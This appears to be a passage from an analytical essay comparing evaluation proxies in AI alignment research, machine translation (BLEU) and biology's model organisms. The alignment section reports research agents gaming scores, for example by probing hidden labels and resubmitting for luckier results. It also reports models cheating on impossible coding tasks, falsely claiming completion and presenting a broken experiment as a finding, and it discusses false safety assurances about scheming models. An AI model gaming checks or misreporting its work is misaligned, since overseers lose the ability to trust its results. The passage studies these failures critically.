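Even if model judgments were free, studies would still need human ones. As N grows, the last term in the margin of error shrinks toward zero, but the term that depends on n stays. In this example, even unlimited model judgments would make 400 human judgments only as informative as about 770. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human judgments a study needs for a given precision, and warns against dropping experts in areas such as safety, where the judgments involve values.

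The method also treats human verdicts as correct, so it keeps any errors that people share. Because it corrects an average rather than individual verdicts, it can't repair the labels used to train a reward model.

If the model makes enough mistakes, the formula can give a less precise estimate than the human judgments alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's verdicts by an adjustable weight. Setting the weight to zero leaves only the human judgments, so a well-chosen weight ensures that adding the model doesn't make the estimate less precise.

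Rare behavior shows why the weight matters. If a behavior occurs in one transcript in 1,000, the errors of the judge from the earlier audit calculation vary about ten times as much as the behavior itself, so the unweighted formula would give a far worse estimate than people alone. Even with the best weight, the judge would reduce the number of human judgments needed by only about 7%.

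## Alignment research done by AI agents

Model judges took over part of the judging in alignment research, while people still devised and ran the experiments. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work unsupervised for hours, now do some of that work too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that in an August 2026 trial at Anthropic, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

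Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and an experienced researcher then needs 10 hours to decide whether to believe the result. Checking makes up 9% of the labor cost if people do everything, but 79% if an agent does the first 100 hours. A project whose results a program can score doesn't need this checking.

| Who does the 100 hours | Scored automatically | Checked by a person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
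| People | $15,000 | $16,500 | 1.1 |
| Agents | $400 | $1,900 | 4.8 |

The example leaves out computing costs and assumes that agents work as fast as people. Both kinds of project become far cheaper, but the one that needs a human reader goes from costing 10% more than the other to almost five times as much.

### Scored questions and fuzzy ones

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for correctness. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to write a rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but anyone can check the answer. The researchers are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which people judge badly in systematic ways.

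A program can score some alignment questions automatically. For example, it can test how accurate a strong model becomes when it learns only from a weaker model's labels by comparing the strong model's answers with an answer key. For an example of a fuzzy question, suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people and then find a method that exposes it. There is no answer key for how much this should reassure them about a much larger model that nobody trained to deceive, and experts may disagree.

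### How honest agents could produce a false assurance

Several proposals would have each generation of agents research the safety of the next. The agents would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be confident and wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

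They start from the claim that many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise. A team trying to make a model more capable can run a benchmark and see whether it improved. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so alignment researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the model they care about. Even automated testing for bad behavior involves deciding which behaviors to look for and how to interpret a transcript.

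Chen and colleagues point out that many known failures already have benchmarks, so a fix can be judged by "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human." A benchmark can show whether the score went up, but people still have to choose the benchmark and decide what the score implies about a model in use. Chen and colleagues accept that their evaluations are only proxies. Some of their benchmarks also use a language model to grade free-form answers, so the objective standard partly depends on a model's judgment.

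Bowkis and colleagues support the next premise, that people judge such tasks badly, with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues agree that physics corrected itself, but they argue that repeated testing corrects errors well only where tests are easy, and that an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

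That reply is strongest for systems much more capable than today's. Developers can learn from current models after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. A few famous mistakes also don't show how often experts misjudge alignment results. Experiments on confirmation bias in people who check AI answers are more relevant, but they mostly tested non-experts.

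Human researchers make errors too, so the argument needs reasons to expect worse from agents. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Another is that agents make mistakes no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also cite company tests as evidence that agents already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and 29% of the time GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. But people detected these cases, which makes them weak evidence about undetected errors.

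Agents' errors may also be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training and may rely on the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. Each study is three times as likely to find nothing if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise from 9 to 1 to

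9 × 3¹⁰ ≈ 530,000 to 1

If all ten studies depend on one shared assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, the odds against scheming are only 27 to 1, or a 3.6% chance of scheming. Someone who missed the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 20,000.

Human researchers also share assumptions. A laboratory could use models from several companies, but model judges from different companies have turned out to share many errors. The laboratory could also base its assessment on a few decisive studies, which are easier to combine. Bowkis and colleagues reply that if an agent picks those studies, people have to trust its choice.

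Debate and similar methods might prevent a false assessment by breaking a hard judgment into easier ones. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, also co-wrote this paper, which finds the existing methods inadequate. Some of the smaller questions would still need judgment. Debate also assumes that the answers fit together like steps in a logical argument, but in a safety assessment each answer is a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another.

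The paper makes a good case that this failure could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Refusing to use agents has risks too, since human alignment research might fall behind if companies automate the rest of AI development. The paper suggests helpful experiments, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them, or testing non-experts on questions that specialists can answer reliably. The second experiment would require paying specialists.

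### Nine agents with an answer key

Anthropic published the first of two trials in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. People face a similar problem when they supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

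The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. A program could compute this because the team had the correct labels, which it hid from the agents. Nobody would have those labels in the situation the experiment simulates.

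Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 an hour. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, their time would have cost about $17,000 at the rate Anthropic paid researchers in August, so the agents got a better result but were not cheaper. The agents also had about seven times as many hours and were free to invent methods.

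One of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, treated each label from the teacher as unreliable evidence. It estimated how often the teacher was wrong on examples of that kind, combined this with the strong model's own guess using Bayes' rule, and trained the student on the corrected labels. Another method trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident in, then on all of them.

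The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the authors had predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In programming, they ran the code to see if it worked, without using either model. Some extracted hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Fixes led to new tricks, and limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours. The team did its main search on the chat task because that was harder to game, but agents could still fit their methods to the test by submitting as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

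The results only partly carried over to other tasks. The best method also worked in mathematics and programming after some retuning, while a second worked in mathematics but failed in programming. Wen and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by only half a point, which could be chance, and the model's guesses were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they elicited those guesses poorly.

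The team also found that checking the agents' ideas took much less time than inventing them would have. This counts against the institute's worry for now, but the team expects the agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if researchers keep rewarding only the score.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their problem, "unlike most of today's alignment research", allowed them to grade outcomes. Chen and colleagues followed the same principle in their August trial. They give three reasons for studying how to fix known alignment failures: success is measurable, human time limits progress, and scored work is comparatively safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues for the third, thus using the institute's warning as a reason to give agents problems that can be scored.

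The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each one, they devised training methods to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score and improved results on a further benchmark the agents never saw. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

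Cheating was rarer than in April. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in two-thirds of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. But the agents' ideas were very uniform. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed the approach of a single 2023 paper. This somewhat supports the premise about correlation, though agents that use the same method don't necessarily make the same errors.

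In another experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimized the score from Anthropic's automated audit, and the same kind of audit measured the final result, so that result wouldn't reveal any blind spots in the model judge.

### Research graded by hand

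Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, tested agents on work that has no automatic score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to give this kind of grading to a model.

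*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that earlier models made. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit too low for other models to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report might have given it full marks. The error is a small example of what the institute fears, except that Epoch's staff caught it.

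Epoch's tasks aren't alignment research, and a score doesn't guarantee that agents will do well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

### Where the agents are pointed

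The two trials are good evidence that Anthropic has given research agents problems it can score. They are weaker evidence about its research as a whole, because any company demonstrating what agents can do needs a way to measure success. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) likewise recommends giving agents "number-go-up" tasks and building more benchmarks for them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls experimental research the most obvious fit for current AI and distinguishes it from conceptual work on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it.

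Whether whole research agendas will follow depends on what people do with the time they save. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to AI agents so that researchers can work on vaguer and riskier ones, and frmsaul hopes for the same. In the example at the start of this section, the $14,600 saved on one scored project would pay for seven projects that a person has to check. But money may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues say they already have far more promising directions than researchers.

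They also expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck. If researchers use the time they save to build new benchmarks, some fuzzy questions may become scorable, but the research agenda will also shift further towards what benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues see a danger that new or rare failures will have no benchmark, leaving agents with nothing to optimize. Neither trial reports how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents, so the prediction remains untested.

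## Machine translation research after the BLEU score

Research agents are too new for anyone to know how they will change what alignment researchers study. Machine translation has a much longer record, because its researchers got an almost free substitute for human judgment, the BLEU score, in 2002 and have argued about it ever since.

Before BLEU, people had to read machine translations to evaluate them. As Freitag, Foster and colleagues recount in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the 1966 ALPAC report rated translations for intelligibility and faithfulness to the original. A research program in 1994 used similar criteria. In *Bleu* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues objected that human evaluations were expensive and could take weeks or months, while developers needed to know every day whether their latest change had helped.

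*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators in the 2025 competition took 72 seconds on average to judge a passage of about 100 words. At that rate, testing one version of a system on 400 passages would take eight hours and cost $400 at $50 an hour. BLEU, Papineni and colleagues' measure, does this in seconds for practically nothing, once somebody has translated the test passages by hand.

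### Scoring a sentence by hand

BLEU compares a machine translation with one or more human reference translations by counting the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) they have in common. For each length from one to four words, the precision pₙ is the share of the machine translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Under a rule called clipping, a sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. If "the" occurs twice in the reference, a translation that consists of "the" ten times scores 2 out of 10 for single words.

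Precision alone would reward a translation for leaving out everything difficult, so BLEU includes a brevity penalty. If the machine translation has c words and the reference has r,

BP = 1 if c > r, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100 and speak of points.

Suppose the reference is "the doctor said she should avoid the medicine until Friday", and two systems offer these translations:

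| N-grams found in the reference | "the doctor said she should take the medicine until Friday" | "according to the doctor she must not take the medicine until Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 9 of 10 | 7 of 12 |
| Two words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| Three words | 5 of 8 | 2 of 10 |
| Four words | 3 of 7 | 1 of 9 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The first translation reverses the doctor's advice but scores more than twice as high as the second, which is correct. Even a translation that stopped after "the doctor said she should" would score higher than the correct one, because all its n-grams match and the penalty for being half as long as the reference lowers its score only to 0.37.

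A single sentence exaggerates the problem, because BLEU pools matches across a whole test set, and a second reference containing "must not take" would have raised the good paraphrase's score. But Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) point out in *Tangled up in BLEU* that researchers in recent years have used only one reference, although BLEU's designers intended several.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compares real translations from two systems that shared about the same number of n-grams with the references. In the reference translation, an Iranian official "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. One system's version used "will not attend" and "interfering", and two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. The other system's version was garbled and never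 mentioned the boycott, and it got 3 and 2.

### What a nearly free score made possible

Developers could now test every change to a system and optimize the system directly for the score. A statistical translation system of the time combined several components, and developers had to decide how much weight to give each one. From 2003 they could use minimum error rate training, which searches for the weights that produce the best BLEU score. The search scores translations of the same sentences under a great many settings, which nobody could have paid people to do. BLEU had much the same role in this training as a reward model has in alignment.

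*Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments*, a 2016 thesis, mentions another benefit, that research groups could cheaply compare their systems. Competitions made the comparisons fairer by giving everyone the same texts. The US standards institute NIST ran one every year in the early 2000s. WMT, originally a workshop and now the Conference on Machine Translation, held its first competition in 2006, when 14 teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, Koehn and Monz (2006) scored the entries with BLEU and also had people rate them.

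### What the score got wrong

BLEU barely constrains word order beyond short sequences. Callison-Burch and colleagues took an 18-word machine translation, cut it wherever a pair of neighboring words didn't appear in a reference translation, and shuffled the pieces. At least 40,320 arrangements scored as well as the original, and most were nonsense. For some longer sentences, the number of such arrangements exceeded 10⁷³.

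No real system shuffles its output like that, so the paper also looks for failures in practice. In NIST's 2005 evaluation of translation from Arabic, the entry that people ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. Across seven entries, BLEU scores explained 14% of the variation in people's ratings of how well the meaning came across, but 87% when that entry was left out. It was unusual because English speakers had chosen between machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise their BLEU scores.

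A second test used Systran, a system based on hand-written rules. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. BLEU was therefore fairly reliable for comparing similar systems, and most likely to mislead a group trying a different approach.

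This could have led researchers to drop good ideas. Callison-Burch and colleagues named projects that added grammatical information, or tried to identify the intended sense of a word, without raising BLEU. They thought these projects might deserve a second look, with people judging the specific improvement each one sought. This is a plausible case of a cheap proxy causing neglect, but they offered no human judgments of those systems, and the changes may not have improved the translations.

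Mathur and colleagues later measured how often BLEU led to the wrong decision, using 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT's 2019 competition. Most published papers reported gains of 1 to 2 points, but people could detect a real improvement behind gains of that size only about half the time. Even among systems 3 to 5 points apart, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. People also found one system better in half the cases where BLEU showed no significant difference.

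The high correlations that researchers cited in BLEU's defense came partly from easy cases. Across 22 systems translating English into German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97, but it dropped to 0.81 when Mathur and colleagues removed two systems that were far worse than the rest. For English to Kazakh, removing two systems lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. Any reasonable measure can identify a terrible system, but researchers mostly need to compare good ones. Using several measures together would have helped only a little, because more than half of each measure's mistakes were common to all five that the team tested.

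### Better measures that hardly anyone used

For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, researchers used BLEU alone, with no other measure or human evaluation, and that share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new measures and showed that they agreed better with human judgments. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% of these measures never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences.

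The price of human judgment may explain why researchers used automatic scores, but it can't explain why they chose BLEU over other free ones. chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, is also free and is easier to reproduce. Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier ones, or felt they knew what a difference of one BLEU point meant. Reviewers reinforced the habit. One was suspicious of a paper because it gave "only METEOR results and no BLEU" (METEOR is another automatic measure).

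Comparisons with earlier work were often unreliable because a BLEU score depends on how researchers prepare the text, and nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 copied scores from other papers. Marie and colleagues raised the score of one system's Japanese-to-English output from 25.5 to 27.8 just by changing how they split up words and punctuation. That is a larger gain than most papers reported for a new method. The share of papers that tested whether a difference was statistically significant also fell sharply after 2016, from a peak of 65% in 2011, although such a test costs almost nothing.

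These habits have lasted. Yang and colleagues found that, of the translation papers they counted from 2020 to 2025, 81.5% used BLEU and 26% used human evaluation.

### A yearly check against people

Researchers know all this about BLEU because WMT has had people judge its competing translation systems since 2006. In 2007 it added a contest for measures like BLEU. Developers submit scores for that year's translations, and the organizers check how closely each measure agrees with the human judgments. Other measures beat BLEU every year up to 2019.

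A group writing a single paper gains little from paying for human judgments when reviewers are satisfied with BLEU. A competition such as WMT solves this problem by collecting the judgments once and letting everyone use them to test new measures. WMT kept its costs down by using participants as judges until 2016, and researchers and crowdworkers after that. By 2019 its organizers were collecting around 1,500 to 2,500 judgments per system for most language pairs.

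The judgments also helped researchers build better substitutes for BLEU. The developers of COMET-22, a neural measure, trained it on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. But after 13 years of contests that BLEU kept losing, four out of five new papers still relied on it alone.

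### When the human judgments were too cheap

The human judgments also had a flaw. Freitag and colleagues hired professional translators to reassess systems from WMT's 2020 competition, six for English to German and six for Chinese to English. The translators saw whole documents and marked every error. The penalty was usually 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, and it was 25 for a passage too garbled to analyze.

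WMT's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation from Chinese last, below all eight machine systems, but the professionals ranked it above all of them. For German, WMT's raters had given last place to a human translation written to paraphrase as freely as possible, while the professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Good paraphrases, which BLEU penalizes, thus did badly with inexpensive human raters too.

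Most automatic measures agreed with the professionals more closely than WMT's human ratings did. This comparison assumes the professionals' error counts are correct, but a separate group of professionals, who rated each passage from 0 to 6, produced nearly the same ranking. The result also weakens some of the earlier evidence against BLEU, because Mathur and colleagues had used WMT's human ratings as their standard. Some of the mistakes they attributed to BLEU may have been the raters' mistakes.

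Because professional raters cost more, Freitag and colleagues calculated how few ratings they could use and still come close to the full ranking of systems. They needed about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

WMT has since switched to professional annotators. In 2025 they spent roughly 2,100 hours making about 106,000 judgments for 14 language pairs. They still disagreed a good deal, with a correlation of only 0.23 between their scores for English to Chinese. Two language pairs had a single annotator each.

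The organizers first ranked all the systems automatically to decide which ones people should judge. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that this ranking might favor systems that use automatic measures to choose between their own drafts. The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but people placed it considerably lower overall. The organizers suspect this happened because its developers had used automatic measures as the reward in training.

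Automatic and human evaluations differed most for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation, but human judges gave it 3 points out of 100. They gave 77 to GPT-4.1, which was well behind in the automatic ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT did better in other languages, with 88 points from human judges for Chinese, almost the highest score, and it was the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs. Still, its Egyptian Arabic result is a public example of over-optimization that would have gone unnoticed without human judges.

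Training systems on an automatic measure also makes the measure look worse. Lavie and colleagues scored each measure by how well its comparisons between systems matched people's, then repeated the test without the systems that developers might have tuned on automatic measures.

| Measure | All systems | Only systems unlikely to be tuned on a measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as model judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
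| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |

BLEU beat COMET-22 on the full set, apparently because developers no longer optimize for BLEU. GPT-4.1 did best at comparing whole systems, but on single passages its agreement with people was 0.489, below BLEU's 0.543. The organizers had not expected the older measures to do so well and can't fully explain it. The test had fewer passages than in earlier years, and they were longer and harder.

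For the October 2026 competition, WMT planned to rely even more on human judgment. Its organizers said people would judge every system except obviously broken ones, and they would no longer publish a preliminary automatic ranking. Many language pairs would have no human reference translation, so BLEU could not be calculated in the usual way. The contest for automatic measures was to continue, with human scores as the standard. Google, Microsoft and Tencent are among those sponsoring the translations and judgments, so the evaluation depends partly on companies that build the systems.

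### The case for BLEU

Even Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU suitable for following broad changes to one system, comparing systems of the same type, and, until a better metric came along, tuning systems. In 2018 a leading conference on language technology gave the original BLEU paper its Test-of-Time award.

Translation improved by human standards while researchers were relying on BLEU. In 2025 people judged the translations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to be as good as or better than the human translation in 10 language pairs. Much of this progress came from neural networks and more data, so it doesn't show that BLEU was the cause. But BLEU didn't prevent researchers from adopting neural networks. BLEU underrated rule-based systems the most, but by 2016 people also rated most of them below statistical systems. Rule-based systems might have done better if researchers had worked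 on them as much in the meantime.

A flawed shared measure may also have been better than none. At $400 a test, a group that tried 1,000 variations would have spent $400,000 on human judgments. Without an automatic score, most groups would have tested far fewer ideas or judged them from a handful of sentences. This argument is strongest for BLEU's first few years. METEOR was available by 2005 and chrF by 2015, so after that the argument still justifies using a free measure, but not using BLEU alone.

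## Model organisms in biology

A model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that biologists study intensively in the hope that their findings also hold for other species, often including humans. Biologists have relied on a few convenient species for more than a century, whereas translation researchers have used BLEU for a little over twenty years, so the long-term effects are easier to see in biology.

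*Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* (Davies, 2007) counted the organisms studied in 4,615 developmental biology papers from five years between 1965 and 2005. Mice accounted for 27% of the papers and fruit flies for 13%. Together with the chicken, the clawed frog, the zebrafish, the rat and the roundworm *C. elegans*, they accounted for more than two-thirds. The rest covered another 280 groups of species.

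### Fruit flies and the first gene maps

Thomas Hunt Morgan, who studied heredity at Columbia University, took up the fruit fly early in the 20th century for practical reasons. The Scientist's *The Fly* lists the insect's short life cycle, many offspring and ease of keeping. A generation takes about ten days, and a female can lay several hundred eggs. Morgan's group kept its flies in hundreds of milk bottles in one cramped room, according to The Scientist's *Lords of the Fly, circa 1910*.

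These large numbers made it possible to map genes. Flies have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and the paired copies swap pieces when a female makes eggs. The farther apart two genes lie on a chromosome, the more often a swap separates them. Alfred Sturtevant, one of Morgan's students, realized he could therefore work out the distances between genes by counting offspring.

In a made-up example, a researcher breeds 1,000 flies and follows three genes, for eye color, wing shape and body color. The eye and wing genes have separated in 50 flies, the wing and body genes in 100, and the eye and body genes in 148. The eye and body genes separate most often, so they are the furthest apart and the wing gene lies between them. Two genes are one map unit apart if they separate in 1% of offspring, so the two shorter distances are 5 and 10 units. The eye and body count is 148 instead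 of 150 because in one fly the chromosomes swapped pieces on both sides of the wing gene, which left the eye and body genes together.

With only 100 flies, the distance of 5 units would have a standard error of about 2 units, too large for a useful map. With 1,000 flies, the standard error falls to 0.7 units. Mice have around seven young in a litter, so the same experiment with 1,000 mice would take more than 140 litters.

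Wild flies would have made the counts unreliable because they carry hidden genes that kill some of their offspring, and others that change how often chromosomes swap pieces. In *Lords of the Fly*, Kohler describes how Morgan, Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges created "standard" flies by inbreeding and distributed them through a network for exchanging stocks. Kohler argues that the laboratory turned a wild insect into an artificial animal, essentially a tool, so productive that it opened many new lines of research.

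Morgan's group bred out variation that made mapping harder, but someone studying wild populations would have wanted to see it. In the 1930s Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had worked with Morgan, went back to wild flies to study that variation, using the chromosome methods that the standard flies had made possible.

### Mice as a standard product

Rader's *Making Mice* traces the laboratory mouse from a pet bred in unusual varieties by "fanciers" to a research animal bred by geneticists such as C. C. Little, who wanted uniform mice for cancer research. To create an inbred strain, breeders mate brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, until the mice are genetically almost identical. Rader's article in Cabinet magazine says that one of Little's backers, Hudson Motor Car Company president Roscoe Jackson, liked the idea of making medical research more like a Detroit assembly line. The Jackson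 Laboratory in Maine planned to use its mice for its own research but had to sell them when it lost its funding, according to Asimov Press' *The Mouse as a Microscope*.

Uniform animals save money even if each one costs as much as any other mouse. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of size δ, a researcher comparing two groups needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

animals in each, where σ is the standard deviation among animals that get the same treatment. If a drug lowers some measurement by 10 units and σ is 20, each group needs 64 mice. If a uniform strain cuts σ to 10, 16 are enough. Enriquez, Mims and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic, microbial and environmental standardization in animal experimentation limiting immunological discovery*, make the same point about genetically varied mice, which give more variable data and require much larger experiments. Most published studies of infection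 and inflammation therefore use inbred strains.

### Do-able problems

Even with a cheap animal, a line of research is attractive only if it suits a laboratory's skills and equipment and somebody is willing to fund and publish it. The sociologist Joan Fujimura called a problem "do-able" when the experiment, the laboratory and the wider world of funders and colleagues fit together in this way. Fujimura (1988) describes an example from cancer research, a "package" that combined the theory that certain genes cause cancer with standard DNA techniques for testing it. A laboratory could adopt both without having to invent either.

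Standard flies and mice came with methods, suppliers and colleagues who understood the results. Funders can strengthen the preference for these species. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) write that competition for grants pushes researchers either to work on model organisms or to argue that their chosen species is one. A biologist who prefers another species may therefore be able to afford the animals but struggle to get a grant.

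Davies's counts suggest that this pressure has limits. The leading species changed order over time, which would not happen if popularity simply attracted more popularity. Research on chickens and rats grew and then declined, while flies and zebrafish overtook older favorites after one or two specialist laboratories carried out large searches for mutant genes. Davies also found that the number of papers fell smoothly from the most popular species to the least studied, with no gap between "model organisms" and the rest. Davies suggests that researchers partly follow problems, and switch when a new problem suits a different species.

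### Why convenient species are a biased sample

Bolker (1995), in *Model systems in developmental biology*, argued that biologists had chosen species for practical reasons and ended up with a sample that was biased as well as small. Bolker reasoned that laboratories need embryos that develop quickly and turn out alike. Embryos turn out alike only if ordinary differences in food, temperature or crowding hardly affect them, which biologists call canalized development. A species whose young grow differently when food is short is hard to study, because two laboratories with slightly different routines will get different results. Biologists who choose species for convenience therefore also choose for insensitivity to the environment, whether they mean to or not.

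A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Suppose half of all species are sensitive to their surroundings, and biologists find 10% of the sensitive species convenient to study but 40% of the insensitive ones. Then only one in five convenient species is sensitive, and that proportion stays the same however many convenient species they study.

Uniform housing hides much of the sensitivity to the environment that remains. If every animal gets the same food at the same temperature, even a sensitive species develops in only one way. Differences between the animals then seem to come almost entirely from their genes, because little else varies. Bolker concluded that these biases affect how biologists think development works and which aspects of it they consider important.

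The way embryologists describe development has a similar effect. They divide it into a numbered series of standard stages so that different laboratories can compare embryos of the same age. The philosopher Alan Love argued in 2010 that these stages are an idealization, made by deliberately ignoring known variation, including variation caused by the environment. A researcher studying how temperature changes development therefore starts from a description that omits such changes. Love discusses two remedies: studying a greater variety of species and dividing development up in other ways.

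### Did biologists neglect the environment as a result?

According to Pfennig (2016), in *Ecological Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, developmental biologists until fairly recently concentrated on a few species in uniform conditions, which encouraged the view that environmental effects on development are rare or unimportant. But Pfennig also gives a reason unrelated to convenience. The biologists who combined genetics with evolutionary theory in the first half of the 20th century deliberately left such effects out, partly in reaction against Lamarck's idea that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during life. Many evolutionary biologists also regarded these effects as noise. Biologists might well have given environmental effects little attention even if fruit flies had been expensive to study.

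Researchers who look for environmental effects on development can sometimes find them in a convenient species. When young *C. elegans* worms are crowded or short of food, they can enter a dormant form that survives for months, and geneticists have studied this switch in detail for decades. Bolker's argument is persuasive about the average convenient species, but there are exceptions.

Others turned to species that respond strongly to their surroundings. Pfennig's examples include water fleas that grow defenses when they detect chemicals from predators, and butterflies that look different in the wet and dry seasons. In *Emerging model systems in eco-evo-devo*, Ledón-Rettig and Pfennig make the case for spadefoot toads, which breed in temporary desert ponds. Some of their tadpoles eat mostly decaying matter and have small jaw muscles and a long gut. If tadpoles of the same species eat shrimp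 or other tadpoles, they can develop into carnivores with large jaw muscles, notched mouthparts and a short gut.

These toads let biologists study whether a trait that first appears in response to the environment can later become fixed by evolution. They are poorly suited to testing the idea directly by breeding because they take at least a year to mature. A 20-generation experiment would take at least 20 years with toads and about seven months with fruit flies. The species that shows the phenomenon most clearly is also slow and expensive to study, much like human raters in research on disagreement.

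Some biologists have found a compromise by choosing organisms that are convenient to study but still show environmental effects. *The Role of Epigenetic Switches in Polyphenism Control* discusses a nematode, a small worm like *C. elegans*, that develops into one of only two forms, so researchers can easily count how often a change in conditions produces each.

### The immune systems of clean mice

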